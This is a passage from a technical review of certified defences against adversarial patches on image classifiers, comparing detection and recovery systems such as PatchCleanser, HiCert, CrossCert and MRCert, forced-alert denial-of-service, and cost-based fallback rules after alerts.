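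The abbreviation "PC" can also mislead, because it refers to three different defences. In the CrossCert and HiCert papers, it stands for PatchCensor, which certifies detection. In the PatchCleanser paper, "PC-ViT" is PatchCleanser running on a vision transformer, and in the *MRCert* paper, "PC" is PatchCURE. Both of these certify recovery. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, certified accuracy is 69.4% for PatchCensor, 62.1% for PC-ViT and 53.4% for PatchCURE. A reader who took the three for one system would mistake these differences for a decline in certified accuracy between papers.

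### Figures from 2021 to 2026

The main ImageNet results for a 2% patch are below, with the year each figure appeared. Alerts do not affect the clean accuracy figures, except for ScaleCert's.

| Year | Defence | Guarantee and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | PatchGuard | Recovery, small windows | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 2021 | ScaleCert | Detection, masks chosen from strong activations | 58.5% | 55.4% |
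| 2022 | PatchCleanser | Recovery, pairs of masks | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 2022 | *ViP* | Detection, single masks | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 2022 | *ViP* | Recovery, voting | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| 2023 | PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout training | Recovery, pairs of masks | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| 2024 | CrossCert | Detection, two recovery defences | 81.8% | 63.2% |
| 2025 | HiCert, threshold 0.8 | Detection, single masks and confidence | 82.5% | 82.0% |
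| 2026 | PatchCURE, tested again for *MRCert* | Recovery, pairs of masks on features | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 2026 | MRCert | Recovery, three masks at a time | 81.3% | 39.5% |

HiCert has a certified accuracy of 82.0% and a false alert ratio of 48.6%. This comparison omits CertMask's 75.5% from 2025 because Lyu and colleagues give no proof of recovery.

The highest recovery figure here dates from 2023. The lower or narrower figures from 2026 don't mean that recovery got worse, because that work had other aims. Zhou and colleagues wanted certificates that also apply to images someone may already have patched, which requires correct labels under more masks at once. Saxena and colleagues worked on traffic signs.

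For recovery, the choice between masking and voting also matters less when there are few classes. In the 2026 tests with 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE certified 53.4% of ImageNet images and the voting defence from CrossCert certified 41.2%. On ImageNette, which has ten classes, they certified 93.7% and 87.6%. Mixing masking with voting in a comparison therefore distorts the gap between detection and recovery by about 6 points on ImageNette and 12 on ImageNet.

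### Tasks with several answers per picture

In semantic segmentation, certified accuracy is a share of pixels. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, Yatsura and colleagues certified an average of 64% of pixel predictions for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image, and 48% for recovery against a patch covering 0.5%. Recovery scored 16 percentage points lower even with a patch half the size, so the gap would be larger at equal patch sizes. Part of the gap comes from the method, since their recovery system hides far more of each image.

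Object detection models draw a box around each object, and an attacker may use a patch to make the model miss one. DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, guarantees that the system will either draw a box on a certified object or raise an alert. ObjectSeeker, published by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues in 2023, gives the stronger guarantee of a box without needing an alert, yet its reported certified results are about 10 to 40 percentage points better than DetectorGuard's. ObjectSeeker does better because it runs an ordinary object detector on masked pictures, while DetectorGuard relies on a classifier that uses only small windows of the picture. PatchCleanser overtook ScaleCert for the same reason.

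Multi-label classifiers list everything they recognise in a picture, such as "car, bicycle, dog". PatchDEMUX, from 2025, treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies a recovery defence to each one. It certifies minimum values for precision (the share of returned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true labels that are returned). A patch might remove "dog" from the list but leave "car" certified, and a single certificate for the whole picture would not show this difference. Neither précision nor recall can be compared directly with a percentage of certified images. A fair comparison with detection would need a detector tested on the same labels, with a rule for whether one alert discards the whole list or only the label in doubt.

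## What an alert, silence or a returned label says about one live image

The operator of a deployed system cannot run the usual certification checks on a live image, because its true label is unknown and someone may already have patched it. The operator has only the system's output. A detection system returns either an alert or a label without an alert, and a recovery system returns only a label.

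### How often an alert means an attack

Unless attacks are very common, most alerts come from clean images. In the 2025 ImageNet test of HiCert, Zhou and colleagues also recorded every alert from the plain one-mask detector. When set up for a 2% patch, it flagged 24.1% of all clean images. The classifier had labelled some of these correctly (13.2% of all images) and the rest wrongly (10.9%).

Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a harmful patch, and the detector always flags it. Among 10,000 inputs, the detector raises one real alert and about 0.241 × 9,999 = 2,410 false ones, so only about one alert in 2,400 is real. More generally, let a be the share of inputs that carry a harmful patch, d the share of those that the detector flags, and r the share of clean inputs that it flags. Then

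share of alerts that are real = ad / (ad + (1 − a)r).

If attackers patch one input in 100, about 4% of alerts are for patched inputs. That share rises to half if attackers patch about one input in five. The figures are similar for traffic signs, since the plain detector flags at least 23% of clean signs in GTSRB.

An alert is much better evidence of an ordinary misclassification than of a patch. On clean ImageNet images, the returned label was wrong for 45% of the images with an alert and 9% of those without one. An operator who inspects hundreds of alerts and never finds a patch has therefore learned little about whether the detector works.

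When a detector alerts less often, each alert is more likely to be real, but the detector misses more attacks. At a threshold of 0.8, the PatchGuard++ rule flagged 0.8% of clean images. It certified 42.4% of images, so if attackers choose images at random, it must flag at least 42.4% of harmful patches. If one input in 10,000 is attacked, at least one alert in about 190 would be real. HiCert flagged 56.6% of clean images at the same threshold, so at most one alert in about 5,700 would be real.

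### What silence rules out

If the clean image had a detection certificate, any harmful patch would have caused an alert, so silence means that the label is correct. The operator cannot check whether it had one, because the clean image may no longer exist. Running the plain detector's certification check on the live image does not help. With the live label in place of the unknown true label, the check only repeats the detector's own test of whether every masked copy has the same label as the whole image.

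Silence from the plain detector does prove something weaker. Suppose the live image x′ has one allowed patch, the detector is silent, and the label is j. For the mask M that hides the patch,

j = f(x′) = f(x′[M]) = f(x[M]).

The classifier therefore gives the clean image the label j too, at least under that mask. An attacker can get "100 km/h" past the detector only if the classifier already labels the clean sign "100 km/h" under some mask.

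Zhou and colleagues also report two measures of what silence is worth on unattacked images. Silent accuracy is the share of images without an alert that have the correct label. The false silent ratio is the share of misclassified images on which the detector raises no alert. These are the ImageNet results for a 2% patch:

| Detector | Clean images with an alert | Silent accuracy | False silent ratio |
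|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.8 | 0.8% | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Plain one-mask agreement | 24.1% | 91.3% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 34.9% | 94.3% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 56.6% | 97.5% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 86.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% |

The classifier alone is right on 82.5% of these images. Its label is hardly more likely to be right when the PatchGuard++ rule raises no alert, but 15 percentage points more likely when HiCert at 0.8 raises none. HiCert achieves this partly by raising alerts on more than half of the images.

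Neither measure gives the accuracy of silent labels under attack, which depends on how the attacker chooses images. If the attacker chooses at random, at most 30.7% of harmful patches can get past the plain detector without an alert, because the other images have certificates. If one input in 10,000 is attacked this way, a silent image has at most about a one in 25,000 chance of carrying a harmful patch. For HiCert at 0.8, which leaves 6.2% of images uncertified, the chance is at most one in 70,000.

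An attacker who knows the system can instead look for images without a certificate, and silence is then not reassuring. At this attack rate, most silent errors would still be ordinary mistakes on clean images. The plain detector raised no alert on a wrong label for 6.6% of clean images, 660 times the share of inputs attacked.

### What a recovery system's label says

The label that double masking returns does not show whether the clean image had a certificate. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee robustness or correctness for individual images in the wild. An operator cannot tell from PatchCleanser's certified accuracy whether the defense can certify the image at hand.

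### Certifying the live image itself

Yatsura and colleagues found a way for some recovery systems to certify a live image without seeing the clean one. If an attacker can turn the clean image into the live image by repainting one region, then repainting the same region can also turn the live image back into the clean one. Write u for the live image and x for the unseen clean image. Whether or not u has a patch, x belongs to A(u), the set of images that one allowed patch can make from u. The system therefore checks that

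for every u′ in A(u): g(u′) = g(u).

If this holds, then g(x) = g(u), so the system would have returned the same label for the clean image.

The certificate proves that no allowed patch changed the label, not that the label is correct. If the system classifies a clean 50 km/h sign as "80 km/h", it can still issue a valid certificate for that label.

A detector's certificate cannot give this guarantee. If the plain detector is silent on two images that differ in only one patch region, it must give them the same label, because some mask covers that region and makes them identical. But the detector might have raised an alert on the clean image, and then the two labels can differ. Yatsura and colleagues point out that the operator would need to check both images but has only one.

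With a voting defence, if the leading label on the live image is ahead by more than 2Δ votes, where Δ is the number of pieces one patch can touch, then a single patch cannot have changed the winner.

A developer also needs to know how many images would keep such a certificate after an attack. Yatsura and colleagues estimate this by certifying clean images against two patches, one for the attack that may already have happened and one for the changes that the live certificate has to cover. In a voting defence, the first patch can reduce the lead by up to 2Δ, so a clean lead of more than 4Δ guarantees that more than 2Δ remains. With the earlier 19-pixel strips and 32-pixel patch, Δ is 50, so the true label needs a lead of more than 200 out of 224 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the clean result has to be at least 213 to 11.

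### Why a harmful patch removes a masking certificate

Double masking can use the same idea on a live image. Since the true label is unknown, the system checks whether every copy with one or two masks gets the label f(u) that the classifier gives to the unmasked image. If so, double masking would have returned f(u) for the clean image too. An operator could run this check on images for which a detector raises no alert, although with 36 masks it takes up to 667 classifier runs instead of 37.

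The difficulty is that the check fails on the images where it matters most. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues prove that if a clean image x passes the check, no patched version that changes the classifier's label can also pass. Let x′ be such a version, and let M be a mask that hides the patch. Then

f(x′[M]) = f(x[M]) = f(x) ≠ f(x′).

At least one masked copy of x′ therefore has a different label from the unmasked image, so the check fails. Double masking still returns the correct label but cannot certify it. Using more masks in the same check does not help, because the label of the copy with only M applied still differs from that of the unmasked image.

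The proof depends on comparing the labels of the masked copies with the label of the whole picture. A system could instead check only that the masked copies agree with one another, since double masking doesn't use the whole picture. This would certify some additional images, but only those where the patch fools the classifier on the whole picture and not on any copy with one or two masks.

### How MRCert certifies patched images

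MRCert avoids the problem by using different checks for images that appear clean and images that appear patched. It finds a label for the live image u as follows:

1. If every copy with one or two masks has the same label as the whole picture, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a one-mask copy whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a copy with two different masks whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and return its label.
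4. If there is none, return the label of the whole picture.

MRCert certifies a label returned at step 1 only if every copy with up to three masks has that label. It certifies a label returned at step 2 only if some one-mask copy keeps its label under any three further masks, four masks in total. It never certifies a label from step 3 or 4.

To see why four masks are enough, suppose that u[M] has the label j and keeps it under any three further masks. Let u′ be any image that differs from u in one patch region, such as the clean original, and let N be a mask that hides the difference. Then u′[M, N] and u[M, N] are identical, so u′[M, N] has the label j and keeps it under any two further masks. Each of the first three steps can return only j, because the label it returns must match that of a copy of u′ whose masks include both M and N. If steps 1 and 2 return no label, M and N pass the test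 in step 3, so MRCert never reaches step 4. It therefore returns j for both u and the clean image.

If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of up to four masks, then the image and all its patched versions receive certificates. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. They measured it on the full ImageNet validation set, using the same base classifier for MRCert and PatchCURE and comparing both with the voting defence from CrossCert:

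| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified when clean | Certain to stay certified after any allowed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
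| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

At 32 pixels, MRCert gives 41.8% of clean images the correct label but no certificate, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack. None of the paper's measures counts certificates for wrong labels, which matter because an operator cannot tell them from certificates for correct labels. Zhou and colleagues warn that voting defences are more prone to certifying wrong labels because they mislabel more clean images.

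The guarantee also weakens quickly as patches grow. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE cannot certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. PatchCURE's condition for two patches is the same as MRCert's round-trip condition, so the last column would fall to zero for MRCert at that size.

Certifying the 50,000 images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. For a benchmark, the developer does this once, before deployment, but a system that certifies live images has to do similar work on each one.

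### MRCert under a real attack

Zhou and colleagues also tested MRCert and PatchCURE on images they had actually patched. They took 500 random images from each of three datasets, used the same attack as in the HiCert test, and kept the most damaging patched version of each image. The attack again used no information about the defences.

On ImageNet, these patches reduced the base classifier's accuracy to 14.6% at 16 pixels and 0.0% at 32 pixels. The two defences performed as follows:

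| Patch width | Defence | Correct label | Correct label with a certificate | Correct label with a certificate, among images that fool the base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 67.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 16-pixel patches fooled the base classifier on 427 of the 500 images, and MRCert correctly labelled and certified 150 of these. PatchCURE certified 64 images in total, all among the 73 on which the patches had failed to fool the base classifier.

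PatchCURE still returned the correct label more often, by 5.2 percentage points at 16 pixels and 13.2 points at 32. This is probably because MRCert accepts a label from a patched image only if the label stays the same under two more masks after the first, while PatchCURE adds only one. MRCert therefore gives an operator proof for some individual labels but fewer correct labels under attack.

The results were better with fewer classes. On ImageNette, MRCert certified 88.1% of the images that fooled the base classifier at 16 pixels and 80.2% at 32. On CIFAR-10, it certified 41.5% and 46.6%.

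An attacker who targeted the certificates might do more damage. MRCert certified 24.8% of the 500 ImageNet images at 32 pixels, but only 15.6% of images in the full validation set are guaranteed to stay certified under every allowed patch.

### When the patch is not the one the defender assumed

All these proofs assume that the live image is either clean or has a single patch no larger than the stated size. The operator cannot confirm this from the image. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines the defence.

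A patch only slightly larger than the masks were designed for can defeat them. Suppose the 36 masks designed for a 32-pixel patch, each 64 pixels wide, face a 40-pixel patch that covers columns 28 to 67 of the image. The mask over columns 0 to 63 leaves four columns of the patch visible, and the next one, over columns 33 to 96, leaves five. No other mask hides more of the patch, so the attacker has some influence over every one-mask copy. The detector may then stay silent on a wrong label even if the clean image had a certificate. The masks completely hide a 40-pixel patch in about two thirds of its possible positions, but the attacker can choose one of the remaining positions.

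The limit applies to a sticker's size in image pixels, which depends on its distance from the camera as well as its physical size. A sticker that appears 32 pixels wide from 20 metres away appears about 64 pixels wide from 10 metres.

Shape can cause the same failure. A strip 2 pixels high and 224 pixels wide takes up less than 1% of the image, but no 64-pixel square can cover it. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, Xiang and colleagues used masks based on six shapes, ranging from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5. This wider protection lowers certified accuracy.

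If the live image has two separate patches, the clean image differs from it in two regions and so is not in A(u). A live certificate then guarantees nothing about the clean image's label. Zhou and colleagues outline a version of MRCert for N patches, but have not yet implemented it or written out a formal proof. For that version to guarantee certificates after an attack, a clean image would have to keep its label under every combination of 2N masks.

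## How an attacker can use alerts to deny service

Clean images cause most alerts when attacks are rare, but an attacker can also cause alerts on purpose. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues raise this as an objection to certified detection. An attacker who can't get a wrong label past a detector can still make it alert every time, so that the system never acts on a label. This can disable a system that has no human to take over, such as a fully driverless car.

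### Why forcing an alert is easy

On an image with a detection certificate, any allowed patch that makes the base classifier return a wrong label must trigger an alert. An attacker can therefore force an alert with an ordinary patch attack on the base classifier, ignoring the masks and the alert rule.

Patch attacks rarely fail against undefended networks. Under the stronger of Xiang and colleagues' two attacks, the undefended vision transformers labelled none of the patched images correctly on ImageNet, ImageNette or CIFAR-10. PatchCleanser certified recovery for 63.6% of the images from ImageNet, 95.4% from ImageNette and 90.2% from CIFAR-10. A one-mask detector with the same network and masks would have certified detection for at least as many images, and would have alerted on every image it certified.

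An attacker can also force an alert without changing the label of the whole picture. The plain detector alerts if a single masked copy has a different label, so the attacker only has to change the label of one copy in which the patch is visible. Suppose one of the 36 masks hides half of the digits on a 50 km/h sign. The classifier still labels that copy "50", but less confidently than the whole sign. A patch may then change the label of that copy to "30" while the whole picture keeps the label "50". The system raises an alert even though its label is correct. An undefended classifier would have labeled this sign correctly, so the detector has introduced a new weakness.

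The other alert rules do not prevent this. The PatchGuard++ rule ignores masked copies with low confidence, so the attacker has the harder task of making the classifier mislabel one copy with high confidence. But if the image has a certificate, fooling the classifier on the whole picture still forces an alert every time. HiCert, the detector that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes alerts easier to force because the patch only has to push the confidence of one masked copy below the threshold, without changing any label.

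Certified detection doesn't limit how many alerts an attacker can trigger, because it only guarantees an alert when the model mislabels a patched image. The false alert ratio doesn't measure these alerts, since it counts only alerts on clean images. A detector could have a false alert ratio of zero and still alert on every patched image.

### Unwavering certification

In the 2024 CrossCert paper, Zhou and colleagues defined a guarantee that does limit forced alerts. They call it unwavering certification. A system with returned label g(x) gives a clean image x this certificate if

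for every x′ in A(x): g(x′) = g(x), and the system raises no alert on x′.

Their example is a self-service border counter that compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. With this guarantee, the counter could still match a certified photo without raising an alert if an injury or covering changed part of the face.

The plain detector's masks cannot provide this guarantee because the patch stays visible in the whole picture and in most of the masked copies, and the attacker can try to change the label the model gives any of these images. Adding a plain detector to a recovery system doesn't help either. Double masking is most useful when the masked copies disagree, and the plain detector alerts whenever they do, even if the recovered label is correct.

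CrossCert instead compares the labels from its two recovery defences, g₁(x) from double masking and g₂(x) from voting. The basic version alerts only when they differ, and gives a clean image x an unwavering certificate if

g₁(x) = g₂(x), and both defences certify x for recovery.

For any patched version x′, the two recovery certificates guarantee that g₁(x′) = g₁(x) and g₂(x′) = g₂(x). Since g₁(x) = g₂(x), both defences return the original label for x′, so no disagreement triggers an alert. This proof works for any two recovery systems because it doesn't depend on masks or votes.

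The full version of CrossCert also alerts when double masking falls back on the majority label. With the original algorithm, this alert would invalidate the guarantee. In the earlier four-mask example, the attacker changed only the label under mask D. The returned label would still be "50", but CrossCert would now alert because double masking fell back on the majority label to return it.

Zhou and colleagues fixed this by testing every mask in the second round, including those that agree with the majority. Mask A hides the patch, so all its second-round copies receive the label "50", and the algorithm returns "50" without an alert. The same happens on any image with two-mask correctness, because the mask that hides the patch always passes. A wrong label still cannot pass, for the same reason as in the original proof.

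### How many images have the guarantee

The table gives the share of all test images that CrossCert labels correctly and gives an unwavering certificate.

| Test set and patch size | Vision transformer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 39.5% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 35.5% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | 52.5% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 39.1% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 78.8% | 57.3% |
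| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 67.7% | 43.6% |

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, CrossCert's transformer certifies 57.8% of images for recovery, 18.3 percentage points more than it certifies as unwavering. No patch can change the returned label on the images certified only for recovery, but an attacker may be able to trigger an alert by changing just the voting defence's label.

The voting defence is probably what limits the share of images with unwavering certificates. In the *MRCert* paper, Zhou and colleagues report that this defence certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images for recovery at this patch size, barely more than the 39.5% that have unwavering certificates. Improving or replacing the voting defence would therefore help more than improving PatchCleanser.

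PatchCleanser alone scores 57.8% on this measure, which is better than CrossCert, because it never alerts and so each of its recovery certificates is also an unwavering certificate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that CrossCert becomes a pure recovery system like PatchCleanser if its two defences are identical. Adding the voting defence gives another 5.3% of images detection certificates but removes unwavering certificates from 18.3%. In return, CrossCert can warn about some images that PatchCleanser would mislabel without an alert, but this helps only if the system can respond usefully to an alert.

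With a 2% patch, another 42.3% of ImageNet images receive the correct label from CrossCert but no unwavering certificate. An attacker may be able to force an alert on these images, but the missing certificate does not prove it. The certification check assumes the worst case, for example that a patch can switch every vote it touches to the same rival label, and a real patch may not be able to do this. CrossCert already alerts on some of these images when they are clean. It is unknown how many of the rest an attacker could trigger an alert on, because Zhou and colleagues did not test CrossCert against real patches.

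### Whether a stop is better than a wrong label

One reply to the denial-of-service objection is that an alert often does less harm than a wrong label. Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argues that in many safety-critical uses a classifier does less harm by abstaining on an attacked input than by mislabeling it. For example, a car that stops for no reason is usually safer than one that drives through a stop sign. An alert is therefore normally an improvement when the patch would have fooled the undefended classifier. The reply does not cover patches that trigger an alert while the label is still correct.

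How much worse a wrong label has to be depends on the certified accuracy of the two systems. In the matched ImageNet comparison by Xiang and colleagues, the detector certified up to 74.3% of images and PatchCleanser certified 62.1%. Suppose an attacker patches every image, an alert costs a, and a wrong label costs a larger amount w. In the worst case, the detector alerts on every certified image, and both systems return a wrong label on every image they have not certified. The average cost per image is then

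0.743a + 0.257w for detection, and 0.379w for recovery.

Detection has a lower loss than recovery if w is more than about 6.1 times a. This compares worst cases, and real attacks would fail on some uncertified images. It also leaves out alerts on clean images, which add to detection's loss even when nobody attacks.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier studies for not penalising a classifier when it rejects an altered input. A classifier trained that way may reject many slightly altered inputs that it could have labelled correctly. The paper instead penalises rejection most for the smallest changes, and the penalty never rises as the changes get larger. The same criticism applies to certified accuracy for detection, which counts an image as protected even if an attacker can force an alert on it at any time.

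### Whether the attacker needs a patch

Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign can often cover or remove the sign, and someone who can reach the camera can cover the lens. Neither certified detection nor certified recovery helps against these attacks. An attacker with that kind of access therefore gains little from forcing alerts.

A patch is more useful than covering the sign if the attacker cannot reach the sign or does not want to be noticed. The threat model allows the patch to be anywhere in the picture, so the attacker could put it on a wall or a parked van behind the sign. The patch can also be much smaller than the sign. A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of an ImageNet picture, while hiding a sign that fills a quarter of the picture takes about 12 times that area. People are likely to report a covered sign, but they are used to seeing stickers, as McCoyd and colleagues observed.

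In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Cruise and Waymo robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and the cars stayed stopped until someone removed the cones. This is only an analogy, since the activists did not use adversarial patches and the incident did not test a certified detector. It makes it more plausible that someone would want to deny service deliberately, but it also supports the reply that an attacker at close range has simpler methods than a patch.

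### Forcing a recovery system to slow down

A recovery system like PatchCleanser never abstains, but an attacker can slow it down by forcing a second round of masking. On an image with a recovery certificate, any patch that changes the label of a masked copy triggers that second round.

The delay depends on how many masked copies receive a label other than the most common one. The times below are calculated for 36 masks at 16.7 milliseconds per run, the speed of the undefended vision transformer in the PatchCleanser tests. They apply to a system that processes one copy at a time, stores its results and never stops a second round early.

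| First-round labels | Dissenters | Classifier runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 agree | 0 | 36 | 0.6 seconds |
| 35 have the same wrong label and 1 is correct | 1 | 71 | 1.2 seconds |
| 17 have a wrong label and 19 are correct | 17 | 495 | 8.3 seconds |
| All 36 are different | 35 | up to 666 | up to 11.1 seconds |

The running time only doubles under a simple attack that fools the classifier whenever the patch is visible. To make the system about 18 times slower, the attacker would have to use a single patch to control the labels of many masked copies of the image separately, and it is unclear whether this is practical. Xiang and colleagues timed PatchCleanser only on clean images, and there seem to be no published timings under attack.

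Unlike forced alerts, the delay has a known maximum, so a developer can plan for it. Challenger masking lowers that maximum to 71 runs. Extra rounds should add little delay in the fastest versions of PatchCURE, which Xiang and colleagues designed to rerun very little of the network.

If the developer has not allowed for the worst-case running time, the system may reach its deadline without a label, which has much the same effect as a forced alert. Xiang and colleagues suggest running PatchCleanser on only some frames of a video to save time. The number of frames should depend on the worst-case running time, since the average on clean images can be far lower.

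An attacker can't slow down the plain detector, because it runs the classifier 37 times whether or not there is a patch. With CrossCert, an attacker can force both alerts and delays. Its modified second round tests one mask after another until one passes, so it may need all 666 runs even if only one first-round label differs.

### Attacks that make other certified systems abstain

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) demonstrated attacks that deliberately make a different kind of certified system abstain. Their paper, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studies classifiers that try to certify each live input against small changes. If the certifier cannot prove that such changes would leave the label the same, the system abstains and uses a fallback, such as a human operator.

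Lorenz and colleagues describe an attacker who interferes with training, either by supplying a model that contains a backdoor or by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The model behaves normally until the attacker adds a chosen trigger to an input. The certifier then fails to prove robustness, and the system abstains. Poisoning 1% of the training data lowered certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing backdoor defences to this attack, but the defences had little or no effect.

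The attack harms the system's availability, but the certifier's proofs still hold and its certified labels keep their integrity. A forced alert from a patch detector has the same effect. These experiments did not involve patches or masking detectors, so they are not direct evidence of how often a patch attack would succeed. Someone attacking a masking detector would not need access to training and would probably have an easier task.

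A recovery system has a similar weakness if it acts only on live images it can certify. Zhou and colleagues proved that a harmful patch removes double masking's live certificate, so an attacker can stop such a system from acting even when its label is correct. MRCert avoids this for only some patched images.

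## What a system should do after an alert

A developer who installs a certified detector must also decide what the system does when the detector alerts. The detection papers give little guidance. Huang and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that asks the driver to take over or makes a cautious manoeuvre. The CrossCert paper suggests discarding the image or passing it to a fallback task along with the warning. The HiCert paper mentions switching to a fallback that handles the input with care. None of these papers specifies how a fallback should work.

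Whatever the developer chooses will get a lot of use. Huang and colleagues measured how often PatchCensor alerts on test images that nobody has attacked:

| Assumed patch size | ImageNet images with an alert | GTSRB traffic signs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24.1% | 28.8% |
| 8.2% | 35.1% | 50.1% |
| 25% | 51.8% | 71.1% |

These networks had extra training on pictures with missing tiles. Without it, PatchCensor alerted on 58.7% of the traffic signs at 2%, about twice as many as with it. This training is therefore worth trying before moving to a larger fallback.

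### Weighing an error against the fallback

The theory of classification with a reject option, in which a classifier may decline to answer, includes a rule for when to use a fallback. Chow proposed the cost-based version in 1970, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Let p be the probability that the label is correct, w the cost of acting on a wrong label, and c the cost of the fallback. Then

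act on the label if (1 − p)w < c, and otherwise use the fallback.

If an error has a loss of 100 and the fallback has a loss of 5, the system should act on its prediction only when p, the probability that the prediction is correct, is above 0.95. The system only needs to know whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

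The classifier's confidence is a poor estimate of p here because an attacker can raise it with a patch. Bad estimates are a problem even without an attacker. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performed badly when the probability estimates were far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

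A developer can instead use error rates measured on labelled images. In the ImageNet test of HiCert, the label was wrong on 45% of the clean images that the plain one-mask detector flagged and on 8.7% of those it didn't flag. Acting on the label would therefore give an average loss of 45 per flagged image and 8.7 per unflagged image. Both are higher than the fallback's loss of 5, so with these values the rule sends every image to the fallback and the plain detector is useless. HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 does better because only 2.5% of its unflagged images have wrong labels, so the system can act on those labels with an average loss of 2.5.

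The next table gives the average penalty per clean ImageNet image, calculated from the alert and error rates that Zhou and colleagues measured. It assumes that each error carries a penalty of 100 and that the fallback never makes an error.

| Policy | Fallback costs 5 | Fallback costs 20 | Fallback costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every label | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Plain detector, fallback on alert | 7.8 | 11.4 | 18.7 |
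| HiCert at 0.5, fallback on alert | 5.5 | 10.7 | 21.2 |
| HiCert at 0.8, fallback on alert | 3.9 | 12.4 | 29.4 |
| Fallback for every image | 5.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

HiCert at 0.8 has the lowest overall loss when the fallback's loss is 5, and HiCert at 0.5 has the lowest when it is 20. When it is 50, ignoring all alerts gives the lowest overall loss.

If staff handle alerts, the cost of a fallback can rise within a single day, because each new alert waits behind the others and a long wait may cost more than the inspection itself. The rule can account for this, since *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rejection cost as c(x), which can vary by input. A developer could make c(x) depend on queue length too.

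This is risky when someone may be attacking. The table covers only clean images, and an attacker who can trigger alerts can lengthen the queue. Once the fallback costs more than 45, a system that follows the rule will start to act on labels despite alerts, including a wrong label planted by the attacker. If a wrong label could injure someone, it is safer to keep the threshold fixed and reduce the number of inputs, for example by slowing the line at a checkpoint or accepting fewer taxi bookings.

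### A checkpoint, a photo service and a driverless car

A staffed checkpoint is the easiest case. The HiCert paper describes a system that recognises faces or items, with staff reducing their scrutiny of whatever passes without a warning. After a warning, staff fall back on the inspection that everyone had before the system was introduced, which can take minutes. If missing a weapon counts as a loss of 1,000 and an inspection as a loss of 5, accepting even HiCert's silent labels at 0.8 without any inspection is too risky, because the expected loss is 25. A lighter inspection still makes sense for them.

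A photo-sorting service has the opposite costs. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a minute of staff time costs 5. Having a person check a photo is never worthwhile, because even a certain error costs less. Leaving the photo unsorted might cost 0.2. With the plain detector's error rates, sorting a photo has an expected error cost of 0.45 after an alert and 0.087 otherwise, so the service should leave a photo unsorted only after an alert. It can also wait days before deciding.

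For a driverless car, ignoring a real attack and reacting to a false alarm can both cause serious harm, and the car has very little time to decide. At 50 km/h it travels 13.9 metres a second. On the hardware in the HiCert tests, one-mask detection took 155 milliseconds, or about 2 metres of road. A full second round of double masking would take about 2.7 seconds, or 37 metres. The car can't wait for that to finish before acting, so it should start slowing down and gather more evidence as it does.

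### Taking another look

The easiest way to get more evidence is to take another picture, either a moment later or from a different angle. This requires waiting for the next frame and running the detector once more. It can resolve an alert caused by glare, a passing lorry, or a masked copy that the classifier narrowly misclassified.

Taking another picture does much less against a patch, because a sticker fixed to a sign stays there in every frame and the attacker can design it to work from many distances. A second picture that raises no alert should not cancel the first alert, because each new frame gives the attacker another chance that all the masked copies will agree on the wrong label. In a closer picture, the sticker also covers more pixels and may be too large for the masks to cover.

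Another source of information helps only if the same patch cannot affect it. A second camera would capture the same sticker, so it could be misled too. A stored map of speed limits is unaffected by the sticker, and the car can check it almost instantly, but the map may be out of date or omit temporary signs. At a checkpoint, an X-ray image can reveal the shape of a gun under patterned paint, but it requires extra equipment and adds a few seconds per item.

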